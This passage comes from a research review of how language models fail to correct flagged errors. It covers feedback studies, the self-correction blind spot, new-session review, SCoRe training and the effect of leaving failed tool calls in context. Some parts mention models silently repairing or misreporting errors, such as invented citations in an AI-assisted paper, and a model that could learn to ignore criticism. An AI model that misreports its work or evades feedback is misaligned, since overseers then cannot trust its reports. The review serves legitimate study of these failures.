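The same questions are not necessarily hard for other models. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed only two. On MMLU Pro, the harder of the two exam sets, all three failed 30 of 163, and on AIME the overlap was proportionally larger, at five of 14. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that failures are often specific to a model, which would be a good reason to send an error to a different one. The comparison slightly exaggerates this, because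 a weak model adds many failures to the total that a stronger model was unlikely to share. More importantly, no model tried to repair another's attempt. Maverick may have correctly answered a question from the start that Scout failed, but that does not show that Maverick could have repaired Scout's solution.

### Forcing a different answer

To test whether solvers would do better if they repeated themselves less, Jiang and colleagues first raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. They started at zero and added 0.15 each round. Scout and Maverick produced more varied answers but hardly any more correct ones, because there are many possible wrong answers.

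Next they added a rule against repetition. The solver wrote 25 answers in each round, and a program discarded any final answer that had already failed and chose at random from the rest. If all 25 had already failed, it chose one of them anyway. Accuracy improved on both multiple-choice and open questions but still fell short of the target. On a four-option question, the rule should reach the right answer by the fourth attempt unless all 25 answers repeat options that have already failed. Evidently that sometimes happened, even though the solver had the advice and ran at a raised temperature.

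### When the feedback contains the fix

People who flag an error in a document often know the right answer and write it down. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this kind of feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, maths and logic, along with answers from OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then planted an error in each answer in four different ways: swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database loses its final clause and becomes an instruction to delete all users.

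Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint, like one a user might type, that included how to fix the error. Two models then revised the 2,000 flawed answers, once with the complaint and once with only a general request to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the planted error was gone.

| Reviser and material | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
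| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The paper's tables list different figures from its text for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the tables, the model fixed 49.2% of planted errors without feedback and 80.8% with it. With either pair of figures, feedback helps a great deal, but the model still leaves about a fifth of the errors in place after a user has explained how to fix them. In a smaller trial with about 400 flawed answers, another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, fixed only 54.7% with the user's complaint and 48.5% without it.

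Gemini's 95.6% is weaker evidence against *Feedback Friction* than it looks, because most of these errors were easy for Gemini. It fixed 86.3% of the 2,000 without a complaint, leaving about 270. When given a complaint that explicitly stated the fix, it fixed 205 of those, so about a quarter of the errors it could not fix unaided remained. Some of these remaining failures may be mistakes by the judge, but that fraction is a better guide to difficult errors than the overall failure rate of 4.4%.

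The errors were also planted, rather than mistakes the reviser had made on its own. Gemini inserted them into otherwise sound answers with the original wording in front of it, and a planted error is little evidence of whether a model understands the subject. In *Feedback Friction*, the solver had already failed the question, the tutor had to withhold the answer, and the models were older. Each of these differences would make repair harder there, so we cannot tell from the two studies how much each one matters. The revision prompt for the planted errors also called the flawed text "the model's response", without presenting it as something the reviser had just said, and models correct errors less readily when a conversation presents them as their own.

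The real complaints came from 1,000 recorded conversations between people and chat models. They are closer to ordinary use than the planted errors, but their scores are much less reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts agreed with a person's using Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors and only 0.24 for real complaints. Many real complaints also did not include the correction, so the judge could assess whether a revision responded to the complaint but not always whether the revised answer was true.

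Vaguer feedback on the planted errors produced smaller gains. Gemini fixed 92.8% when the feedback identified the problem but not the solution, and 89.7% when it indicated only that the answer was wrong. Qwen, a small model, fixed about 66% and 60%. Giving Qwen the solution as well as the problem raised its rate by about 15 points.

*RefineBench* (2025) offers similar evidence from a wider range of work. It contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields and scores each answer against a checklist of requirements. Over five rounds, most models improved markedly with feedback but barely at all when they had to decide for themselves what to improve. Without the checklist, they had trouble telling which items still needed work. An answer that lacks a required item may be easier to fix than one that rests on a misconception, so these gains do not directly apply to the errors that persisted in *Feedback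 Friction*.

### Choosing the wrong draft

A successful fix can still be lost if a model is then asked to choose between versions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected the 205 cases in which Gemini had removed the planted error when given the complaint but not without it. They showed both versions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked which was better, without mentioning the complaint. It chose the corrected version in 54.6% of cases and the version that still had the error in 39.0%, and called the rest ties. With real complaints, it chose the version that addressed the user's point only 34% of the time.

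Revisions made without feedback tended to include more improvements in style, such as tidier formatting, and the judge seems to have rewarded these. The judge also had trouble noticing that another model had corrected an error, especially if it could not find that error itself when revising. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed the complaint to fix it.

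Asking the model which of two drafts is better is therefore a poor way for the analyst to check a correction, because the model may well prefer the smoother draft with the 12% in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more reliable on the planted errors when it was given the complaint and asked whether the revision addressed it, which is how Don-Yehiya and colleagues scored the fixes.

### Newer models

All five solvers in *Feedback Friction* date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the shortfalls it reports are for models now well behind the leading ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the best models of late 2026. The 15-to-25-point gap on AIME in particular should not be read as current, because a model that solves nearly every problem at the first attempt makes few errors for feedback to correct.

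The closest recent test is in *LEAF* (2026), where language models control a robot directly. *LEAF* examined how well three current models recover from their own failures on eight of the harder tasks. The same model retried each failed attempt once at each of four levels of feedback, using a fresh agent each time, so differences between the levels cannot come from differences in the failures.

When given the physical cause of the failure, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 14 of 15 retries (93.3%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 11 of 18 (61.1%), though the samples are too small for the exact rates to mean much. The researchers concluded that diagnosis is the main bottleneck for the strongest agents. Once Opus had the cause, it planned its own recovery and adjusted the plan using the robot's visual and tactile feedback. The researchers attributed Sonnet's remaining failures to difficulty carrying out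 the movements. o4-mini's labels blurred this distinction between failing to take in an explanation and being unable to act on it.

Opus did far better than one would have predicted from *Feedback Friction*, but the conditions were also easier. The explanation could reveal the answer, the robot's surroundings gave more feedback during the retry, and each agent started afresh, whereas the solvers in *Feedback Friction* saw a growing record of their own failed attempts.

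## Experiments on errors presented as the model's own

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with labels marking each passage as the user's or the model's. When the analyst objects to the 12% figure in the original chat, the figure appears under the model's label. The model might be less likely to correct it there than under the user's label, even if it could work out the right figure. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting identical errors under each label.

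### One error under two labels

One item in the test asks for 1 + 1. In the first version, the user asks the question and Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3." The model can continue from there, but in Tsui's example it ends its turn. In the second version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. It corrects the answer to 2 and suggests using a calculator or counting blocks.

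A model that corrects the error only in the second version evidently knows enough to correct it in the first. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error shown as the model's) / P(correct | error shown as the user's)

where each P is the share of items on which the model ends with the right answer. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when it was the model's own. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. Because the measure is a ratio, a weak model can have a large blind spot while failing under both labels. On the hardest set, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 89%.

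Tsui used three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial ones, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 school maths problems with worked solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake. The third has 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that a language model had really made, though usually not the model under test. Tsui ran all three on 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors the models corrected, and its last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

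| Questions | Error shown as the user's | Error shown as the model's | Model's error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors presented as its own, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected about one in 286. Most companies with closed models do not let outsiders write the start of a reply, but Anthropic allowed it for two models that Tsui tested. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking puzzles from Tyen and colleagues' collection.

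The two versions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its label. Once a reply contains "The answer is 3", it is complete, and the model will most likely stop. If the error is in the user's message, the model has to write something, and a reply to a wrong answer naturally starts by disputing it. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of label and position. Flagging an error gives the model a new turn in which to respond, so it should remove part of the blind spot.

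### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui's explanation is that models are trained on few examples of writers correcting their own mistakes. Developers turn a general language model into a chat model by fine-tuning it on examples of good replies, which are mostly free of errors. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hold on", in several collections of such examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example had none. In two collections generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170.

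To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably learned a habit of checking rather than any new maths. Some of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors. On school maths, the share of its own errors that it corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but the share of the user's errors that it corrected fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, but would have fallen only to 44% if the model had still corrected 65.2% of the user's errors.

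Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to the leading models of 2026, most of which reason before they answer.

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every item in the test contains an error, so the test does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. That is a real risk, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" has this effect.

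Tsui also tried to change the effect of the label from inside the model. As a model processes a text, it has an internal state at each token, which is a long list of numbers. Tsui recorded the state h at the last token of each error, once under each label, and averaged the difference over N items:

d = (1/N) × Σ (h_model − h_user)

Subtracting a multiple of d should make the model treat an error labelled as its own more like one labelled as the user's. Subtracting three times d raised Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, and subtracting five times d raised it to 31.4%. A random change of the same size never raised the rate above 2.8%, and adding d lowered it to almost zero. The d that Tsui calculated from school maths also worked on the other two sets for this model, although the strongest setting did worse than the middle one on the trivial questions.

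This is good evidence that the label itself affects correction in small models. Tsui tested only two, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On school maths, even the strongest setting closed only about half the gap between the labels. At that setting, Llama sometimes started a new turn before correcting itself, which suggests that d partly encodes whose turn it is to speak. "Wait" hardly moved the internal state in the direction of d, so it must work in some other way.

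In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or shrinks. Let J_t be the matrix describing how a small change in the state at one step alters the next state, and let F be the product of these matrices over the whole text. The spectral radius ρ of F is the size of its largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which each repeated application of F magnifies a disturbance. According to the theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word like "Wait" removes it exactly when the word's relative strength κ, between 0 and 1, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

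These two claims are inconsistent. If ρ is 1.5, the threshold for κ is −0.2, and every word passes it. The threshold is above zero only when ρ is below 1, and then the theory predicts no blind spot. The proof also derives that κ is below the threshold, whereas the theorem states that it is above. In addition, the proof treats the user's errors as fixed text and the model's own as disturbances to its state, although both were fixed text in Tsui's tests. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within about 3%, but a close match cannot support a condition that every word meets.

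### Planted errors and real ones

Tsui planted nearly all of the errors in these tests, rather than using the model's own, to be sure that a model could correct them. Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

To test real errors, Tsui took three small models' wrong answers from two existing collections and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the type of question, for a total of about 74 out of 988. Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected 65.2% of the planted school maths errors when they were presented as the user's, corrected 9.9% of its real maths errors in the larger collection. Some of those errors came from olympiad problems, but excluding the hardest sources raised the figure only to 12.4%.

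The difference makes sense because a planted error is usually something the model would have been unlikely to write, so it looks wrong when the model reads it, while the model is prone to repeat a real error whatever the label. Tsui regards 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. But these figures probably overstate the label's effect, because some of the answers would have come right on any second attempt. Tsui did not run the comparison that would settle this, which is a second attempt with the error still labeled as the model's own. Larger models may also make more errors that they can catch.

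Planted errors may also understate the problem. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged their own work more leniently in the conversation where they had produced it than in a new one. The effect was weaker or absent for work by others.

On present evidence, changing the label alone leads models to correct few real errors. If the analyst's model misread the spreadsheet because it tends to misread that kind of column, presenting the 12% to it as the analyst's own figure probably won't help much.

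### Adding a request to check

Tsui does not tell the model that anything is wrong. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to flagging the error by asking models to check their reasoning. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without objecting. They then told it to audit its reasoning, identify any wrong intermediate result and correct it. In some versions they also repeated the false claim, word for word, as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. The model had a new turn and the same instruction in every version.

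Models were much more likely to name the error when the claim was repeated under an outside label. Llama 3.3 70B named it in none of 30 maths tasks when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 26 when it also appeared in memory. Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks each, and found significant increases of 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of them. Repetition alone does not explain the increase, because a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B only from 16.7% to 23.3%, while a copy in memory raised it to 70.0%.

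Llama got 70.0% of the final answers right without the extra copy in memory and 56.7% with it, while Qwen got 76.7% right without it and 80.0% with it. Neither change is significant with so few tasks. The models often recalculated the value correctly without mentioning that the old one was wrong. In the calculator version, Llama named the error in only one of 30 tasks but still got 86.7% of the final answers right. Recalculating was presumably easy because the rest of the reasoning was the model's normal work, with only the false claim inserted.

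Chen and colleagues conclude that the failure to self-correct comes largely from the label. Their main results support this for naming an error but not for repairing it. Another test does suggest that the label affects answers. On maths tasks that Qwen had solved correctly, it gave a false claim as its final answer 83.3% of the time when the claim was inserted into its own reasoning, compared with at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where 76.7% of answers were right, though the two experiments used different tasks, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

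Vague warnings rarely got the models to name the error. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it named the false claim in only 3.3% of the tasks, and when they warned it about its arithmetic, it named the claim in none. Qwen again usually recalculated the right answer without comment. In a long document, silent repair is risky because nothing prompts the model or the analyst to update the sentences that depended on the old figure.

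A specific flag avoids much of this. If the colleague's message quotes the sentence containing the 12%, the error also appears under the user's label, as it did in the experiment. This helps only if somebody has located the error. The first draft also remains in the context, and its wording may make the next draft more likely to repeat the mistake.

### Reviewing in a new session

Opening a new session removes the earlier conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, ten each of program code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and each piece contained five planted errors. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, three times each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its remarks that matched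 a planted error. A perfect review scores 100%.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original instructions and the work | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not clearly better than a single review there. The 1.5-point difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance. Even in a new session, the reviewer on average found only 1.4 of the five errors and made about three remarks that matched none of them, though some of those remarks may have been fair criticisms.

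In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew the claim for two of them in the revised version, mainly because Song excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the reviewer's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. With that run included, all three differences would have been significant. The remaining result is confounded by language, because the reviews in the old session were in Korean and those in the new session were in English.

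The scores also depend on the rule used to match remarks to errors. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a follow-up, reports an F1 of 37.6% for new-session review, up from 28.6%, and attributes the rise to a matching rule that handles Korean word endings better.

More importantly for flagged errors, the study measures only whether the reviewer found an error. The instructions asked for a suggested fix, but Song did not score the fixes. The colleague has already found the 12%, so the analyst needs to know whether a new session would repair it better, which the study did not test. A new session may also lack information that the repair requires. If it receives only the bus report and not the spreadsheet, it cannot discover that the figure should be 2%.

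Song's own paper is a small example of errors surviving review. One Claude session wrote the draft, and a second found 15 errors in it, two critical. A later session found that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names and that three more references were missing. Song then published a version that still said new-session review had come first in all three runs, when it had done so in one. Song also attributed figures to Tsui that are not in Tsui's paper.

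Song found these errors later, after reviewing the records of each run and checking every citation against its source. Claude helped recalculate the numbers and revise the text, so nearly the same workflow that had let the errors through also repaired them. This is only one case, and nobody knows how many errors remain. But the successful check compared the paper with outside records, which a reviewer who sees only the finished text cannot do.

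### Training models to revise

If the blind spot comes from training, developers may be able to train it away. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early attempt, Google DeepMind's SCoRe. The researchers started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of 500 maths problems at its first attempt. When they told it that there might be an error in its solution and asked it to correct any it found, its score fell to 41.4%, because it changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 10% of its wrong ones.

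The obvious remedy is to train the model on examples of successful revision, and Kumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. They fine-tuned the model either on cases in which it had corrected itself or on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. With both methods, revised answers scored at most 1.8 points higher than first answers. When they added examples in which a right answer stays right, the model trained on pairs made no corrections and scored 55.0% both before and after revision.

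The models trained by imitation made only minor edits to their first answers, and often none. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can do well on the training problems either by learning to improve a poor first answer or by learning to give its best answer immediately and leave it alone. Both can score equally well in training, but the second is easier to learn. They make this argument about ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program rewards right answers and the model adjusts to earn more reward, and where the same thing happened. The argument seems to apply at least as well to imitation, because in the examples where a right answer stays right, a copy of the first answer is a perfect revision.

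The second weakness of imitation was that the examples contained mistakes the model had made before training, while the trained model made different ones. As training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. The version trained on pairs repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when each revised its own programs, the pair-trained version's score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. The pair-trained version's skill at repairing another model's errors evidently did not carry over to its own. The two tests are only loosely comparable, because they used different sets of problems and the fixed set had no working programs for the model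 to break.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore cannot succeed just by improving the first answer. In the second stage, both answers count, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number chosen in advance. If α is 2, the second attempt scores 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

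On the maths problems, the trained model scored 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. This gain of 4.4 points fell to 2.2 without the first stage of training and to 2.6 without the bonus. The regression rate fell from 30% to about 2%, but the repair rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%, so roughly 85% of the wrong answers were still wrong after the second attempt. SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone, which is valuable when nobody knows which answers are wrong but much less so when a person has already flagged an error.

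The only feedback SCoRe's model received was the general request to look for an error. Some later methods train with written criticism, which is closer to what the analyst's colleague provides. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes one that trains a model to produce answers that would receive a given comment. The researchers then ask it for answers that would receive praise, collect new comments on those answers, and repeat the process. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses written feedback over several rounds of revision. As in *Feedback Friction*, the feedback in its tests is not allowed to reveal the answer.

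Most of this work aims to improve the first answer, so that the user never has to complain. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a model's revised answers as examples of what it should have written the first time. A second method trains the model to predict the criticism it will receive. Both methods improved first answers on puzzles, maths and creative writing. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved the second answer but barely changed the first, which the researchers consider a shortcoming.

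The ordinary method may be the more useful of the two for someone with a flagged error, because the second answer is what matters to them. But Song, Chen and colleagues also point out that this method rewards a right second answer whether or not the model used the criticism, so a model could learn to ignore the criticism. One way to test this would be to replace the criticism with irrelevant text after training and measure how much of the improvement remains.

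## Experiments on leaving the failed attempt in view

When the analyst pastes the colleague's comment into the original chat, the model writes its fix with the failed draft still in its context. The draft might help by showing the model what to avoid, or it might make the same words more likely. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured which happens after an agent's action fails. All six models in the study are very small (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), so the results may not hold for the models most people use.

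### How a recorded failure changes the next attempt

Agents act through tool calls, which are short commands such as find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann'). The harness, the software around the model, runs each call and adds the call and its result to the context. After a failure, the model therefore writes its next call with its own faulty call and an error message still in its context.

Gumaan built a simulated office with 12 tools and prepared calls with typical mistakes, such as a misspelt tool name, a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. The experiment compared how likely the model was to write each faulty call before and after the harness recorded its failure. Gumaan calls the difference the corrective gain:

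G = log p(failed call | context before the attempt) − log p(failed call | context with the call and its error message)

The gain is positive when recording the failure makes the call less likely, as intended, and negative when it makes the call more likely.

These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The average gain was −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely, and a whole call of about 17 tokens became about 35 million times as likely. (Gumaan describes this as a change in odds, but the formula gives a ratio of probabilities.) The increase is less dramatic than it sounds because the models had hardly any chance of writing that exact faulty call to begin with.

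Two other measures are easier to interpret. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the relative probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan also found that under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

The 19% average comes almost entirely from three models in one family, SmolLM2, which repeated the failed call exactly in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases. Of the other three models, one did so in 3% of cases and two never did. However, all six became more likely to choose the failed call from the four candidates.

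The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats, because it shares most of its wording with the failed one, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more. Gumaan found a similar effect per token in a second test, where three of the models were given Python programs with planted bugs and the error messages those bugs produced.

### Copying and meaning

The models might have misunderstood the error messages, or the presence of the failed call might have made its wording more likely whatever the message was. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This splits the effect into two terms:

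copying term = log p(failed call | call and neutral reply) − log p(failed call | context before the attempt)

meaning term = log p(failed call | call and error message) − log p(failed call | call and neutral reply)

The two terms add up to −G. In the simulated office, the copying term averaged 14.5 nats and the meaning term 2.8, so about 83% of the effect came from having the call in the context at all. The meaning term would have been strongly negative if the models had used the error message well, but it was slightly positive, perhaps because the messages repeated the names of the tool and the argument. In the Python test, the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error messages made repetition less likely, but the copying term was far larger.

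The neutral reply might have read as mild approval, so Gumaan also tried a message that falsely reported success. The models were about as likely to repeat a call marked as successful as one marked as failed.

Changing the wording of the error message made no measurable difference, even when the message named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the message made repetition slightly more likely, by 0.7 nats, and a second failure of the same call added 3.3 nats. These increases seem to conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose models named an error more often when a second copy appeared under an outside label. But a model can name an error and still be more likely to repeat its wording, and the models in that study were much larger.

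### Four remedies

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each, so the model was now making its own errors. The table compares the standard harness with four alternatives. The middle column gives the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failed call in the same task.

| What the harness did after a failure | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
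|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error message (standard) | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Kept everything but banned the failed string | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted the attempt | 80% | 33% |

The description gave the error, such as a badly formatted argument, without quoting the call. The ban blocked the last token that would complete a failed call. With only 24 tasks, the reductions from the instruction and the description could be due to chance, but the effects of the ban and of deletion are clear.

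Deleting the failed attempt did worst because it restored the context that had produced the error. The model used greedy decoding, so it always wrote the same thing in the same context and repeated the mistake until it ran out of steps. If a model makes the same failed call five times in a row, four of the calls (80%) are repeats, so the measured rate is about as high as it could be.

A model can write something different on its second try if there is some randomness in how it generates text, but PaLM 2 often still repeated its wrong step in tests by Tyen and colleagues.

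This does not contradict the modest success of new sessions in *Cross-Context Review*, where the reviewer received the finished work and a different task, so its context differed from the one that had produced the errors. If the analyst opens a new chat and resends the original request and spreadsheet, that is like deleting the failed attempt, and 12% may well come back. Adding a note that an earlier draft took passenger numbers from the wrong column is closer to Gumaan's advice, which is to change the context after a failure without adding the failed action itself.

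Less repetition did not mean more correct work. In one task the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. Under the standard harness it made the same faulty call five times. Under the ban it added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument, which also failed. Of the remedies, only the instruction raised the number of tasks solved, from 10 to 14, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

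In one passage, Gumaan still writes that the description raises task success and the instruction increases repetition, the reverse of the results in the table. Gumaan had replaced an earlier run after finding a flaw in its prompt, so the passage may be left over from that run, which would make it another example of a fix made in only one place.

The effect was weaker in larger models. Within the SmolLM2 family, the gain was −23.9 nats for the smallest model and −13.9 for the largest. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 billion and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the estimate.

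### A formula for contaminated retries

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a mathematical model of the same problem. Suppose a task has T steps and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. In the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, its record stays in the context and raises the failure rate per step to ε₁. The chances of success are then p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T for the first attempt and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T for each later one, and the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

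1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applied this to a coding agent called Verdent, which resolved 76.1% of the software problems in a standard test at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would resolve 98.6%, or 17.4 percentage points more than Verdent did. To match the actual result, p₁, the chance of success in each later attempt, must be 11.3%. Assuming eight steps per task, Yang calculates failure rates of 3.4% per step in the first attempt and 23.9% in later ones, a ratio of 7.1.

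The ratio depends on the assumed number of steps. It would be 3.7 with one step and would approach 8 with very many. Yang also reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but this fit was guaranteed because p₁ was calculated from the same figure that the model reproduces.

More importantly, the context may not have caused any of the 17.4-point gap. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* mentions "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say that failed attempts stayed in view. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce the same pattern. In Yang's own comparison, two other agents started afresh for each of five attempts, so no failed attempt could have contaminated the next. Assuming that every attempt had an equal, independent chance of success still overestimated their success by 37 and 35 points. Yang attributes those gaps to differences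 in problem difficulty, but Verdent's smaller gap to contamination.

Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. This follows from the formula's assumption that a cleared context restores the original chance of success, p₀, whatever has just happened. But if a model makes the same mistake every time in the same context, a second clean attempt has no chance of success. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a compromise for coding agents. When a run looks likely to fail, the harness starts a new one without the old conversation but offers the earlier code changes as optional, unverified material.

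### Tests on larger models

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model tried to solve problems either from scratch or after reading one or two wrong drafts, which it was told to verify first. The drafts came from the open models that did best on each task, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never saw their own errors.

The strongest models lost little accuracy. With one wrong draft in view, GPT-5's average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems fell from 86.0% to 83.1%. The four sets together contain only 60 problems, so this drop could be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 60.7% to 46.8%, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 50.7% to 17.5%. Gemini 3 Pro also appears to have lost little, but half of its 12 scores are identical to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be a copying mistake.

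In another version, which is close to the analyst's situation, Cheng and colleagues told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most benchmarks. One benchmark, tested only on open models, was a puzzle in which the solver must combine four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so Cheng and colleagues could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Even with the warning, new solutions were closer to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. The models seem to have reused parts of the draft's method, not just its final answer.

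A model can also recognise that a draft is wrong and still follow it. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft wrong, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without a draft. Two Nemotron models largely recovered, and sometimes did better than they had without one.

In one remedy, the model planned a strategy before seeing the draft, then kept only the useful steps. On graduate-level science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 35.7% to 54.9%, close to the 58.2% it scored without a draft. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it judged a draft wrong. Its accuracy on one of the maths sets rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below its 51.9% without a draft, and it became worse at using correct drafts.

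Cheng and colleagues chose problems that the models supplying the drafts sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and this choice favours starting from scratch in the comparison. If a model nearly always misreads a particular spreadsheet, removing the old draft will help less.

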